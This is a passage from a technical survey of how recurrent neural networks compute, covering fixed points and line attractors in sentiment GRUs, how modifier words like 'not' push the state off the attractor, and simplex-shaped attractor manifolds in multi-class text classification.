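A fixed point is defined for one constant input, but a network that reads text gets a new input at every step. How much this matters depends on how quickly the state approaches the fixed point. In the one-number network $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, a constant input $x$ gives a fixed point at $x/(1-\lambda)$, and each step multiplies the state's distance from it by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.999$ and an input of 0.2, the fixed point is at 200, but reading the word once moves the state from 0 only to 0.2, so the fixed point is a poor guide to the effect of a single occurrence. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the state covers 85% of the distance in one step and follows the fixed point closely as the input changes.

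Some tasks have a natural input to hold constant while searching for fixed points. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* studied recurrent networks that answer questions about cause and effect, and kept the question input on during the search. Each question had its own approximate line attractor, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1. The sentiment analysis instead relies on the zero-input dynamics, so it has to assume that a short word vector disturbs them only slightly. This assumption would fail for a word that strongly changed the recurrent Jacobian.

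In the Continuous Thought Machine, the fixed point of the neural state keeps moving. The version that *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* analysed has 4,096 neurons and classifies an image in 50 internal steps, or ticks. The image features stay the same throughout, but the network also keeps a running record of which neurons are active together and uses it to direct its attention at the next tick. This record changes at every tick, and the fixed point changes with it.

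The study found fixed points by freezing the memory at a given tick and applying the update rule repeatedly. The state converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. At these fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. The network's actual state was on average 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point, but 41.4 from the current tick's.

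Most of this lag follows from the strong attraction. One update takes the state most of the way to the fixed point, but by then the memory has changed and the fixed point has moved. The untrained copy was drawn to its fixed points even more strongly, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.05. The median was 0.24 in a control that combined trained image features with an untrained recurrent part. Training did make the dynamics more non-normal. The ratio of the greatest one-step stretch to the largest eigenvalue was about 7 in that control and about 23 in the trained network.

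Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report a comparison of fixed points between trained and untrained copies of the sentiment networks. This control would show whether training creates the slow mode or the gates provide one from the start.

The fixed points of the Continuous Thought Machine carry information about the image, but no single one holds the final answer. At the first tick, a simple classifier could identify the correct class out of 50 from the fixed point 82% of the time, slightly more often than from the state itself. When the study held the neural state constant after tick 4 while the memory kept recording it, accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%, even though the network became more confident. The answer depends on the range of states the network passes through and on the memory that accumulates them, and a search that freezes this memory can't show how it does so.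 These results come from one trained network on one dataset, although two smaller versions also had attracting fixed points.

### Curved and switching approximations

A linear approximation can also fail because the state moves too far from the fixed point. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a nonlinear model on a curved surface. The method starts from a true fixed point and follows its slow modes outwards along a spectral submanifold, the smoothest surface that is tangent to the slow directions at the fixed point and that trajectories never leave. Polynomials describe both the shape of the surface and the motion on it. Unlike a single linear system, this model can cover several isolated fixed points or a limit cycle. For the sine-wave task, a two-dimensional surface includes the limit cycle, which the linear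 approximation misses.

Marraffa and colleagues applied this to a 100-unit network for the motion-and-colour task of Mante and colleagues. With the sensory inputs off, they found a stable fixed point with one slow mode near the starting state. They reinterpret the line attractor as the slow curve through that point. With a steady sensory input, the curve has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. The input shifts the unstable point along the curve, and the network's choice depends on which side of that point the state starts. In one case, the input's push along the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly.

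This conflicts with the simple account, in which the state adds up evidence along a line. But Marraffa and colleagues held the input constant, while Mante and colleagues tested brief pulses. A network can respond to a pulse like an integrator and still settle on a choice under steady input. A word in a text is more like a brief pulse than a constant input. A separate curve for each of thousands of words would also be much harder to interpret than one line along which each word moves the state.

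Marraffa and colleagues object to slow points because the cutoff for calling a point slow is subjective and because, they say, linearization is valid only around true fixed points. They are right that the cutoff is a choice. The second objection is too strong for short-term predictions, since a Taylor expansion works at any state if it includes the step the network takes there. But a slow point can't support a conclusion about where the state ends up in the long run. Their own method doesn't replace the search for fixed points, because it needs a known fixed point or other steady state to start from.

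Switching linear models, such as the one that Smith, Linderman and Sussillo trained alongside a recurrent network, use different linear equations in different parts of the state space. A single linear system can't capture several attractors, but a switching model can, although Marraffa and colleagues say that neither can. The two-unit network with mutual inhibition, for example, is linear in each region of its state space, and after the second change of weights it has an attractor at each end. A switching model can therefore represent both a slow line and the choices at its ends, but anyone using one must also explain when the network moves from one linear system to another.

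## How the networks handle "not" and "extremely"

Shuffling the words of a review would hardly change the output of a network that only counted words along a line. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took networks trained on ordinary Yelp reviews and shuffled the words in the test reviews. The gated networks lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy, while shuffling did not affect the accuracy of the vanilla network or the bag-of-words model.

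The four-point drop from shuffling is larger than the GRU's lead over the bag-of-words model, so the GRU scores below that model on shuffled text. This is probably because shuffling both breaks up phrases like "not bad" and puts "not" in front of words that the reviewer never negated, and the GRU treats these accidental phrases as real ones. The test therefore shows that gated networks use word order, but it exaggerates how much they gain from it.

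A sum of word weights can't handle negation. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the score, "bad" subtracts 1 and "not" adds some number $n$. Then $n$ must be below −1 for "not good" to be negative, but above 1 for "not bad" to be positive. "Not" has to change the contribution of the words after it. Words such as "not" and "extremely" are modifier words, and words that carry the sentiment, such as "good" and "awful", are valence words.

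### A second number beside the score

A network with two numbers is enough to show how this can work. The values are invented. Let $s$ be the running score and $m$ a second number that is normally zero:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v(x_t), \qquad m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + u(x_t)$$

The valence $v$ is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for all other words. The modifier strength $u$ is 1 for "extremely", −2 for "not" and 0 for all other words.

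| Phrase | $m$ before the last word | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | +1 |
| extremely good | 1 | +2 |
| not good | −2 | −1 |
| not bad | −2 | +1 |
| not a good | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Without words, $s$ stays where it is and $m$ shrinks to zero, so the states with $m = 0$ form a line attractor. A valence word moves the state along this line. A modifier word pushes the state off the line, which changes the effect of valence words until the state relaxes back to it. With three other words between "not" and "good", the contribution of "good" is close to zero, and later words have almost their normal effect.

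A linear approximation at a point on the line doesn't capture these effects. The effect of "not" on "good" comes from the product of $m$ and $v$, and a first-order expansion drops products of small quantities. The analysis by Maheswaranathan and colleagues relied on such expansions, so it couldn't explain phrases like "not bad".

To capture the product, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearize in the word alone and leave the state where the modifier has put it. With $h^{\text{mod}}$ for the state just after the modifier word, the effect of the next word is:

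$$h_t - F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)}\; x_t$$

If the input Jacobian differs between $h^{\text{mod}}$ and the line, the same word has a different effect in the two places.

### A toy language with two modifiers

They first tested the idea on an artificial language with known rules. The words "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. "Extremely" doubles the valence of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. In "good not bad the good extremely awesome", the valence words contribute +1, +1, 0, −1 and +4. "Awesome" keeps its sign because it is the fifth word after "not". The total is 5, compared with 3 if "not" and "extremely" are ignored.

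Each training review consisted of 50 random words, and the network had to output the correct running total after every word. The trained GRU had a line attractor for the total. "Extremely" pushed the state off the line for one step and "not" for four steps, matching the range of each modifier. The linear formula predicted the readout well, with estimates that averaged about 92% of the size of the true changes.

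The recurrent Jacobian also reflected the return to the line. Apart from the slow mode, three modes stood out, one that decayed very fast and a pair that oscillated. The push from "extremely" aligned best with the left eigenvector of the fast mode, and the push from "not" with those of the oscillating pair. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the fast mode's component from the state after "extremely", the word no longer affected a following "bad". Removing the oscillating pair's component did the same for "not".

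The oscillation may result from the rule for "not". In this language, "not" must fully reverse the next four words and leave the fifth unchanged, but the effect of a single decaying mode starts to weaken at once. A pair of oscillating modes can sustain its effect for longer and then lose it faster.

Under the language's rules, "not extremely good" should count as −2, but the two-number example gives +0.4 because the pushes from "not" and "extremely" largely cancel. A network that follows the rules therefore cannot just add up the effects of modifiers on one scale. The test did not cover repeated negation, since the training reviews never contained a second "not" within four words of the first.

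The toy network was trained with a target after every word, whereas a network trained on real reviews gets one label for the whole text. The toy experiment shows that a GRU can process modifiers by moving its state off the line attractor, so the next step was to look for the same behavior in the GRU trained on Yelp reviews.

### Finding the modifiers in Yelp reviews

In real text, nobody has marked which words are modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo let the network's own derivatives pick them out. Starting from a point $h^*$ on the line, they fed in one word and computed how much the input Jacobian had changed:

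$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}, \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$$

In this study, the input vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so each column of the input Jacobian is the immediate effect of one word. The matrix $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$ shows how the effect of every possible next word has changed. The study summarized this matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and repeated the calculation for the 10,000 most common words.

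Most words changed the input Jacobian very little, and a few changed it a lot. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo counted a word as a modifier if the norm of this change was above 0.1. They call the threshold arbitrary but report that the results don't depend much on it. The words above it included familiar modifiers such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

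"Zero" makes sense because reviewers write "zero stars", but "poisoning" is harder to explain. The norm adds up changes for all words and in all directions of the state space, including those that never affect the prediction, so a word can have a high value without modifying sentiment.

When blank input followed "not" or "extremely", the network's state left the line attractor and returned within about 5 to 10 steps. This movement doesn't appear in the usual plots of the first two principal components. It was found only by searching for places where the input Jacobian changes.

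### Barcodes and the modifier plane

To see how a modifier changes the prediction, they multiplied the change in the input Jacobian by the readout weights $w$:

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^{\top}\,\Delta J^{\text{inp}}\,x$$

The result is one number for each following word $x$, the change in that word's immediate effect on the readout. They computed this number for the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words according to a bag-of-words model, and plotted the 200 numbers side by side as a barcode.

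The barcode of "the" is close to zero throughout. After "extremely", positive words become more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words lose some or all of their positive effect or turn negative, and negative words shift strongly in the positive direction.

A barcode measures only the immediate effect on the readout. Whether a modified word still affects the readout 50 words later depends on how much of the change enters the slow mode. To measure that, one would use the left eigenvector $\ell_1$ in place of $w$. In this GRU, a word's immediate effect on the readout is larger than its lasting effect.

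Next, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states that each modifier word led to, removed any component along the line attractor and applied PCA. Two components captured 96.2% of the variance, so the modifiers push the state into what is nearly a plane. Intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" are on one side of it and negators such as "not" and "never" on the other. The number $m$ in the example above also has opposite signs for the two groups.

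The two directions in the plane differ mainly in how fast the state returns. The mean time constant is 2.6 words for the first and 4.3 for the second. Five words after a modifier, about 15% of the push remains in the first direction and 31% in the second. After 20 words, only 1% remains in the second. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the effect of modifiers as lasting "tens of tokens" in one place and "a few words" in another, and the time constants fit "a few words" better.

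With two speeds, the network can make the effects of some words last longer than those of others. The word "stars" has a large barcode value for the fast direction but not for the slow one, and "zero" and "five" push the state only in the fast direction. This suits phrases like "zero stars" and "five stars", where the number comes right before the noun.

### The bilinear formula

The input Jacobian changes in a simple way across the plane. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe it as the Jacobian on the line plus a small number $P$ of correction terms:

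$$J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[(h^{\text{mod}} - h^*) \cdot m^p\big]\, A^p$$

The vector $m^p$ is a direction in state space, and the dot product is the distance that the modifier has pushed the state in that direction. The matrix $A^p$ contains the change in every word's effect per unit of this distance. As the state relaxes back to the line, the distance shrinks, and so does the correction. The formula is bilinear because a word's effect depends on the product of the state's displacement and the word itself. In the two-number example, this is the product of $m$ and $v$.

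One term accounts for 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words, two terms for 96% and three for 98%. If one term were enough, all modifiers would change the following words according to the same pattern and differ only in strength and sign. The second term adds 13 percentage points, so a single scale from "not" to "extremely" doesn't quite describe how the modifiers differ.

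These percentages measure how well the formula fits one matrix per modifier word. They don't measure how often it would classify a review correctly.

### Removing the modifier directions

To test whether the network needs these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the GRU and, after every word, removed the hidden state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace. They used three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it.", a version with "extremely" and "definitely", and a version with "not" and "don't". Normally the predictions for the three differ as expected. With the subspace removed, all three followed nearly the same course, as if the modifiers weren't there, but the network still counted the valence words.

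Over the whole test set, the removal cost about as much accuracy as shuffling the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

This is much stronger evidence than the plots and barcodes, because it changes the network's processing and selectively destroys the ability being studied. But removing three random directions is a weak control. In a 200-dimensional state space, they contain on average only 1.5% of the state's squared length, so removing them would probably have little effect. Removing three directions in which the state varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace would be a harder comparison.

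It would also be useful to do the opposite experiment and add the push off the line to the state without showing the network "not". If that push is all that "not" contributes, a following "good" should count as negative.

### The first and last words of a review

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find that the network's initial state $h_0$, which training also adjusts, is some distance from the line attractor. The barcode of $h_0$ resembles that of "extremely", so the network processes the opening words as if an intensifier came before them. This effect fades as the state approaches the line.

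Removing the modifier plane from the initial state alone lowered accuracy by 0.17 points (68 reviews) on the test set and 0.23 points (1,150 reviews) on the training set. Removing a random plane made no difference. Giving extra weight to the start of a review has a small but plausible benefit, since many reviewers open with their verdict. It could also offset some of the fading of early evidence along an imperfect line attractor.

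The last words also count for more, for a reason that doesn't involve modifiers. Besides the slow mode, two other modes, with time constants of about 20 and 7 words, respond strongly to valence words and affect the readout. They add to the effect of a recent word and then decay. After 50 words, 8% of the 20-word mode's contribution remains and practically none of the 7-word mode's. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed both modes, the temporary part of the response shrank or disappeared.

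To test whether this matters, they added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, which gives the temporary effects time to fade. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, which could be chance. If padding changed the classification of just 100 test reviews, a net loss of 20 would be two standard errors from zero, and with more changes it would be less unusual. The training set loss of about 1,000 reviews is much too large to be chance, but the network had already seen those reviews.

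### Adding modifiers to a word count

If the GRU's advantage over a word count comes from modifiers, then adding modifiers to the word count should close the gap. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built a series of such models. In the simplest, each modifier word $m$ has a strength $\alpha_m$ and a time constant $\tau_m$, and it rescales the weights $\beta$ of the words that follow:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_t \big[1 + a(t)\big]\,\beta(x_t), \qquad a(t) = \sum_m \sum_{s} \alpha_m\, e^{-s/\tau_m}$$

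The inner sum runs over the distances $s$ from word $t$ back to earlier occurrences of modifier $m$. More flexible versions replace $a(t)\,\beta(x_t)$ with $a(t)\,\beta_{\text{mod}}(x_t)$, which gives each word a separate weight when it follows a modifier. A modifier can then change "good" and "bad" by unrelated amounts instead of multiplying both by the same factor. Similar terms can emphasize the beginning and end of the review. All the models with modifier words used 400 modifiers.

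| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end emphasis, shared weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With start and end emphasis, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, shared weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With both, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

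On Yelp, the full model recovers 2.06 of the 2.27 points between the bag-of-words model and the GRU, or about 90%. Most of this gain comes from modifiers with separate weights. Adding start and end emphasis brings another 0.23 points, close to the 0.22 points the GRU lost in the two experiments on the first and last words.

The full model is still a sum that a reader can break down word by word, but it is much larger than a bag-of-words model. With a vocabulary of 90,000 words, it has about 540,000 parameters by the published count, compared with 90,000 for bag-of-words. Half of these are modifier weights, divided into three sets because three bilinear terms explained 98% of the variation. However, the printed formula multiplies all three sets by the same $a(t)$, so merging them into one would not change any prediction. Either the formula is missing an index or the model is simpler than described.

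The result is weaker on IMDB, where the full model recovers 1.28 of the 2.12 points by which the LSTM leads the bag-of-words model, or about 60%. The full model also beats the GRU by more than a point, so the share of the GRU's advantage it recovers has no clear meaning. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported different IMDB accuracies in 2019, and by those figures no network would have an advantage over the bag-of-words model to explain.

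Even on Yelp, similar accuracy doesn't prove that two models work the same way. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), which introduced the Yelp data, a linear model that counts phrases of up to five words has an accuracy of 95.64%. This is nearly the same as the full model's accuracy, although the exact split into training and test reviews may differ. The phrase-counting model has no modifiers and no decay. It has a separate weight for "not bad" because that phrase is common enough to be on its list of 500,000.

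The evidence that the GRU uses the modifier mechanism therefore comes from the Jacobians and the removal experiment. The word counts show that such a mechanism could explain the accuracy. Comparing which reviews the augmented model and the GRU misclassify would be more informative than comparing how many they misclassify.

The GRU also doesn't use all the information in word order. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports error rates of 3.44% and 2.90% on Yelp for networks that process short stretches of words, compared with 4.16% for the GRU.

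### Modifiers as phrases

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, arrive at a related account from the other direction. Instead of asking how the state changes the effect of a word, they ask how a word changes what happens to the state. They expand the update rule around a hidden state of zero, but keep the full dependence on the word:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + J(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

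Here $g(x_t)$ is the state that the word would produce from zero, and $J(x_t)$ is the recurrent Jacobian at zero with that word as input. For the phrase "not good", starting from zero, this gives:

$$h \approx g(\text{good}) + J(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$$

The first term belongs to "good" alone and the second to the two-word phrase. For longer texts, the state is a sum with one term for every phrase that ends at the current word. In a second-order expansion of the update rule, this account and the bilinear formula both use the term that contains the product of state and word.

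Sun and Lu trained networks on the Stanford sentences and computed these terms for 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives, with and without "not". In the GRU and the LSTM, the phrase with "not" generally had the opposite polarity to the adjective. A simplified model built on the vanilla network's version of the terms failed to reverse negative adjectives. All the models learned "very" less well than "not" at first, possibly because "not" occurred 4,601 times in the training data and "very" 1,729 times. Results for "very" improved when the classifier used the average over all positions instead of only the last one.

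They also trained the simplified recurrence from scratch. The GRU version reached 85.3% on the two-class Stanford data, compared with 84.9% for a real GRU, and 89.6% on IMDB, compared with 87.2%. Products of state and word therefore seem to be enough for this task. The expansion is less reliable as an approximation to an existing network, because it requires the hidden state to stay close to zero, and the Yelp LSTM's state does not.

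In both accounts, a word can only modify what comes after it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expect that a network reading from right to left would have backward modifiers, such as the ending "-less" in "soulless". Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, can combine "not" with the negated word more directly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". To a lesser extent, the models also suppress the word that "not" applies to.

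## Classification with more than two classes

A network needs only one running score to judge whether a review is favourable, but it may need more to sort news into four subjects or reviews into five star ratings. To find out how many, Aitken and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs on three kinds of task: choosing one of several unrelated classes, choosing a rating on an ordered scale, and choosing any number of labels. Results were broadly similar across the three architectures. The networks' slow points spread over triangles, planes and squares instead of a line. Line attractors and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called attractor manifolds.

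### Why three classes need two numbers

A classifier with $N$ exclusive classes computes a score $y_i$ for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose the score for each class is the number of words in a text that are evidence for it. A text with four words for sports and one each for business and science has scores of (4, 1, 1), which give probabilities of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. A text with scores of (5, 2, 2) gets the same probabilities.

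Subtracting the average from each set of counts gives (2, −1, −1) in both cases. The three resulting numbers always add to zero, so any two of them determine the third. In general, a network that tracks the relative evidence for $N$ classes has to store $N-1$ numbers. With two classes, it stores one number, which is the score in the sentiment networks.

The subtraction also explains the shape of the manifold. Texts of up to $L$ words can have any counts between (0, 0, 0) and the three extremes $(L, 0, 0)$, $(0, L, 0)$ and $(0, 0, L)$. After the subtraction, (0, 0, 0) is at the centre of an equilateral triangle and the extremes are at its corners. Four classes give a tetrahedron in the same way. Triangles and tetrahedra are both simplexes, and $N$ classes give a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions.

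The argument shows that $N-1$ numbers are enough, but a network could also store the total amount of evidence, which has no effect on the answer. Aitken and colleagues had expected networks with three classes to use a three-dimensional cube. However, training does not favor keeping the total, and a penalty on large weights discourages it.

### Triangles and tetrahedra

The first test used a toy language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct class was the one whose evidence word occurred most often. With three classes, two dimensions contained more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states, which filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards its own corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word hardly moved it.

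The readout has one weight vector per class, and each vector pointed at one corner of the triangle, so the class whose corner is nearest to the final state gets the highest score. Aitken and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to ten classes, using ten random initializations for each number of classes. With $N$ classes, $N-1$ dimensions were enough on average to capture 95% of the variance.

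The same shapes appeared with real text. AG News contains short descriptions of news articles, averaging 35 words, in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Networks trained on three of the categories produced a less regular triangle than the toy language did. A word like "football" pushed the state strongly towards the sports corner, while most words had little effect. With all four categories, the GRU and the LSTM formed a tetrahedron. Subsets of DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia abstracts sorted by subject type, gave matching results for three and four classes.

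Linearizing the three-class networks around their slow points gave two modes that last about as long as a document, both in the plane of the triangle. Four-class networks had three modes that last this long. Almost all other modes decay within a few words, and as with the line attractor, this is the more informative result.

In a GRU trained on three AG News categories, every point in the triangle moves by less than about 0.003 per step, so a state would drift by at most 0.1 over an average description. Points in a few areas near the corners move even more slowly. Aitken and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of these points are exactly fixed. The pattern would fit a continuous attractor that has broken up into separate attractors near the corners, with slow drift between them.

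### Star ratings

Aitken and colleagues trained networks to predict star ratings from Yelp and Amazon reviews. For five-class Yelp, two dimensions contained more than 98% of the variance, and the fixed points formed a plane with two slow modes. Neither the Yelp nor the Amazon networks used four numbers, which five exclusive classes could require, or a single sentiment score, which might be enough for ordered ratings if each rating took up one section of a line.

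The two dimensions roughly correspond to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild). "Horrible" pushes the state in a different direction from "poor", so several mild complaints don't add up to one severe complaint. "Okay" counts as evidence for three stars.

A toy language that gives each word a sentiment score and an intensity score reproduced this pattern. "Awful" has a sentiment of −2 and an intensity of 1, while "bad" has a sentiment of −1 and an intensity of −½. A text with two uses of "bad" has the same total sentiment as a text with one "awful", but its total intensity is −1 instead of 1. The language's rules give the "bad" text two stars and the "awful" text one. A toy language with only sentiment scores matched the real networks less well.

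Aitken and colleagues also found a plane when they used only three ratings (one, three and five stars). They attribute this to the order of the ratings, but three unrelated classes would also need two dimensions. The five-class result is better evidence for an effect of order, because five unrelated classes would need four dimensions and the ordered ratings need only two.

### Predicting the dimension from word counts

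Aitken and colleagues estimate from the training data alone how many dimensions a network will use. They make a table of how often each word occurs in each class and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into patterns, each consisting of one weight per word and one weight per class. The singular value of a pattern measures its size, and the square of that value gives its share of the table's variation. The predicted dimension is the number of large singular values.

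Here is a small invented table for star ratings:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| bad | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| okay | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| good | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| amazing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| the | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

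The last two columns are the result of the following calculation:

1. Subtract each row's average, because a word that is equally common in every class is evidence for none of them. The row for "awful" becomes (6, 1, −2, −3, −2), and the row for "the" becomes all zeros.
2. Look for patterns that the rows share. Every row is a mixture of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), which rises with the rating, and (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), which is high for extreme ratings and low for moderate ones. The row for "awful" is −2 times the first pattern plus 1 times the second.
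3. Check that the patterns are at right angles. Their dot product is zero, and so is that of the two columns of word weights, so these are the patterns that the decomposition finds.
4. Multiply the length of each column of word weights by the length of its pattern. This gives singular values of $\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10} = 10$ for sentiment and $\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{14} \approx 8.4$ for intensity.

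The squared singular values are 100 and 70, so sentiment accounts for 59% of the variation and intensity for 41%. Five classes can have up to four patterns, but two describe this whole table. If each class had its own word and all the words were equally common, the same calculation would give four equal singular values.

In the real five-class reviews, two singular values explain more than 95% of the variation, which matches the plane. For three AG News categories, the decomposition also gives two dimensions, and it arranges the classes the same way as the network's readout vectors. But a table of counts contains no information about word order, so it can't predict the extra directions that a network uses for words like "not".

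### Emotions that can occur together

When more than one label can apply to the same input, the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, so the total amount of evidence matters. A comment with strong evidence for two emotions should get both labels, and one with weak evidence for both should get neither, although the difference between the two scores may be the same. The network therefore has to store $N$ numbers for $N$ independent labels.

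In a toy version with two labels, the states filled a square. With three labels they filled a cube, which amounts to three line attractors at right angles. If each of the eight possible combinations of three labels were a separate class, the simplex argument would give seven dimensions instead of three.

The evidence from real text is weaker. GoEmotions is a set of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Aitken and colleagues kept only "admiration" and "approval" and resampled the comments so that all four combinations of the two labels were equally common. They found a two-dimensional manifold, as predicted.

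Adding "annoyance" as a third label left the fixed points mostly two-dimensional, with two slow modes instead of three. The suspected cause is imbalanced data, since few comments have more than one label. If nearly every comment has exactly one of the three labels, the task is close to choosing among three exclusive classes, and two numbers are enough to track the evidence. The evidence for a cube of fixed points therefore comes only from the toy language.

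### How regularization changes the dimension

The data determine the dimension only within a certain range of training settings. Aitken and colleagues added a standard regularization penalty to the training objective, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps weights small. As they increased $\lambda$ for the star-rating networks, accuracy mostly fell gradually but dropped sharply at a few values. The plane collapsed to a line at the first of these drops, and the line collapsed to a point at the second.

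A GRU trained on Amazon reviews with $\lambda = 0.72$ had a line attractor like those in the sentiment networks, except that its readout vectors divided the line into five sections. A single score can therefore produce all five ratings, though less accurately. After the attractor collapsed to a point, no mode lasted as long as a document, but the networks still did better than chance. Aitken and colleagues have no explanation for this. Perhaps the fast modes retain the last few words, which may be enough for a rough guess.

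With less regularization than in the main experiments, the star-rating networks used more than two dimensions and were more accurate than a bag-of-words model. Their accuracy fell when the words were shuffled, so they had learned to use context. As the penalty grew, the networks stopped using context before they lost the plane. The networks with clean planes had therefore lost much of their sensitivity to word order. Even in the weakly regularized networks, though, the first two principal components nearly separated the five ratings, so these networks still seem to rely mostly on the plane.

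With four AG News categories, a strong penalty flattened the tetrahedron into a square. Four classes can be paired as opposite corners of a square in three ways, so a random arrangement would put sports opposite world news in about a third of the networks. In 30 training runs, sports was never opposite world news. It was opposite business in 26 runs and opposite science and technology in four. These two pairs also have the strongest negative correlations in a bag-of-words model (−0.81 and −0.61), meaning that words that count for sports tend to count against the other class.

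The word statistics help determine which directions matter most, and the penalty affects how many of them the network keeps, so predicting the exact dimension requires knowing both.

### Seven and sixteen intents

*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* tested the simplex picture on SNIPS, a set of about 14,500 requests with seven equally common intents, such as playing a song or getting a weather forecast. The networks had only about 10 to 20 units. Their final states formed seven clusters at roughly equal distances from the starting state, and each readout vector pointed almost exactly at one cluster, as expected if the clusters lie at the corners of a simplex.

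The predicted number of dimensions for seven classes is six, but in one comparison in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (January 2026), four dimensions captured 95% of the variance in a GRU and a vanilla network, and five did in an LSTM. The number also changed with layer size. According to the 2024 study, networks could use fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy.

This is consistent with the softmax argument, which concerns storing the relative evidence for every class. A network can identify the right class with fewer dimensions. For example, seven readout vectors could point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and a state along one of them would get the highest score for that class. A short request also contains little conflicting evidence, so the network may not need all six numbers.

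The fixed points differ more from the simplex picture. From more than 25,000 starting states, the search found a few isolated attractors and saddles instead of a filled shape. A 16-unit GRU had three attractors and four saddles, and a 10-unit vanilla network had five attractors and 16 saddles. If the search found every attractor, the GRU couldn't keep seven answers distinct indefinitely. The task doesn't require this, because the network gives its answer right after the last word.

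The strict cutoff may explain part of this difference. Both studies accepted only points that move by less than 0.00014 per step, but the AG News triangle includes points that move about 20 times as far. At 0.003 per step, the state would drift only 0.03 over a ten-word request, while the clusters lie four to six units from the starting state. A search with a looser cutoff might therefore find a slow surface that connects the attractors.

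The 2026 study also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel in which almost three quarters of the examples have the intent "flight". The study analysed the 16 of ATIS's 26 intents that occur in both the training and the test data. The network used nine dimensions instead of the predicted 15, but this number mostly reflects the common intents, because a direction that separates only a few rare requests adds almost nothing to the total variance.

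Overall accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 71% for always answering "flight". Many rare intents had no cluster of their own, and their states shared a crowded region. The network never correctly identified "meal", which had six training examples.

The study distinguishes two causes of failure. Either the final states for an intent don't form a separate cluster, or they do but the readout vector points in a different direction from the cluster. Its example of the second is requests for a flight number. Their cluster is fairly distinct, but the cosine between the cluster's direction and the readout vector is only 0.57. The network recognized only two of the eight test examples.

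The distinction is useful because changing the readout alone might fix the second problem. But the scores for rare intents are unreliable. The intent "flight_time" has only one test example, so the study's perfect score for it is weak evidence about the network. "Quantity" has three test examples, and its score is low despite a well-separated cluster and a well-aligned readout, because the network also assigned other requests to it.

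### Translating one word at a time

The simplex also appears in a task that doesn't require counting evidence. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, trained networks to translate sequences of letters into numbers, one letter at a time. An encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. At each output step, an attention mechanism compares the decoder's state with all the encoder's states and averages them, giving the most weight to the encoder states that match best.

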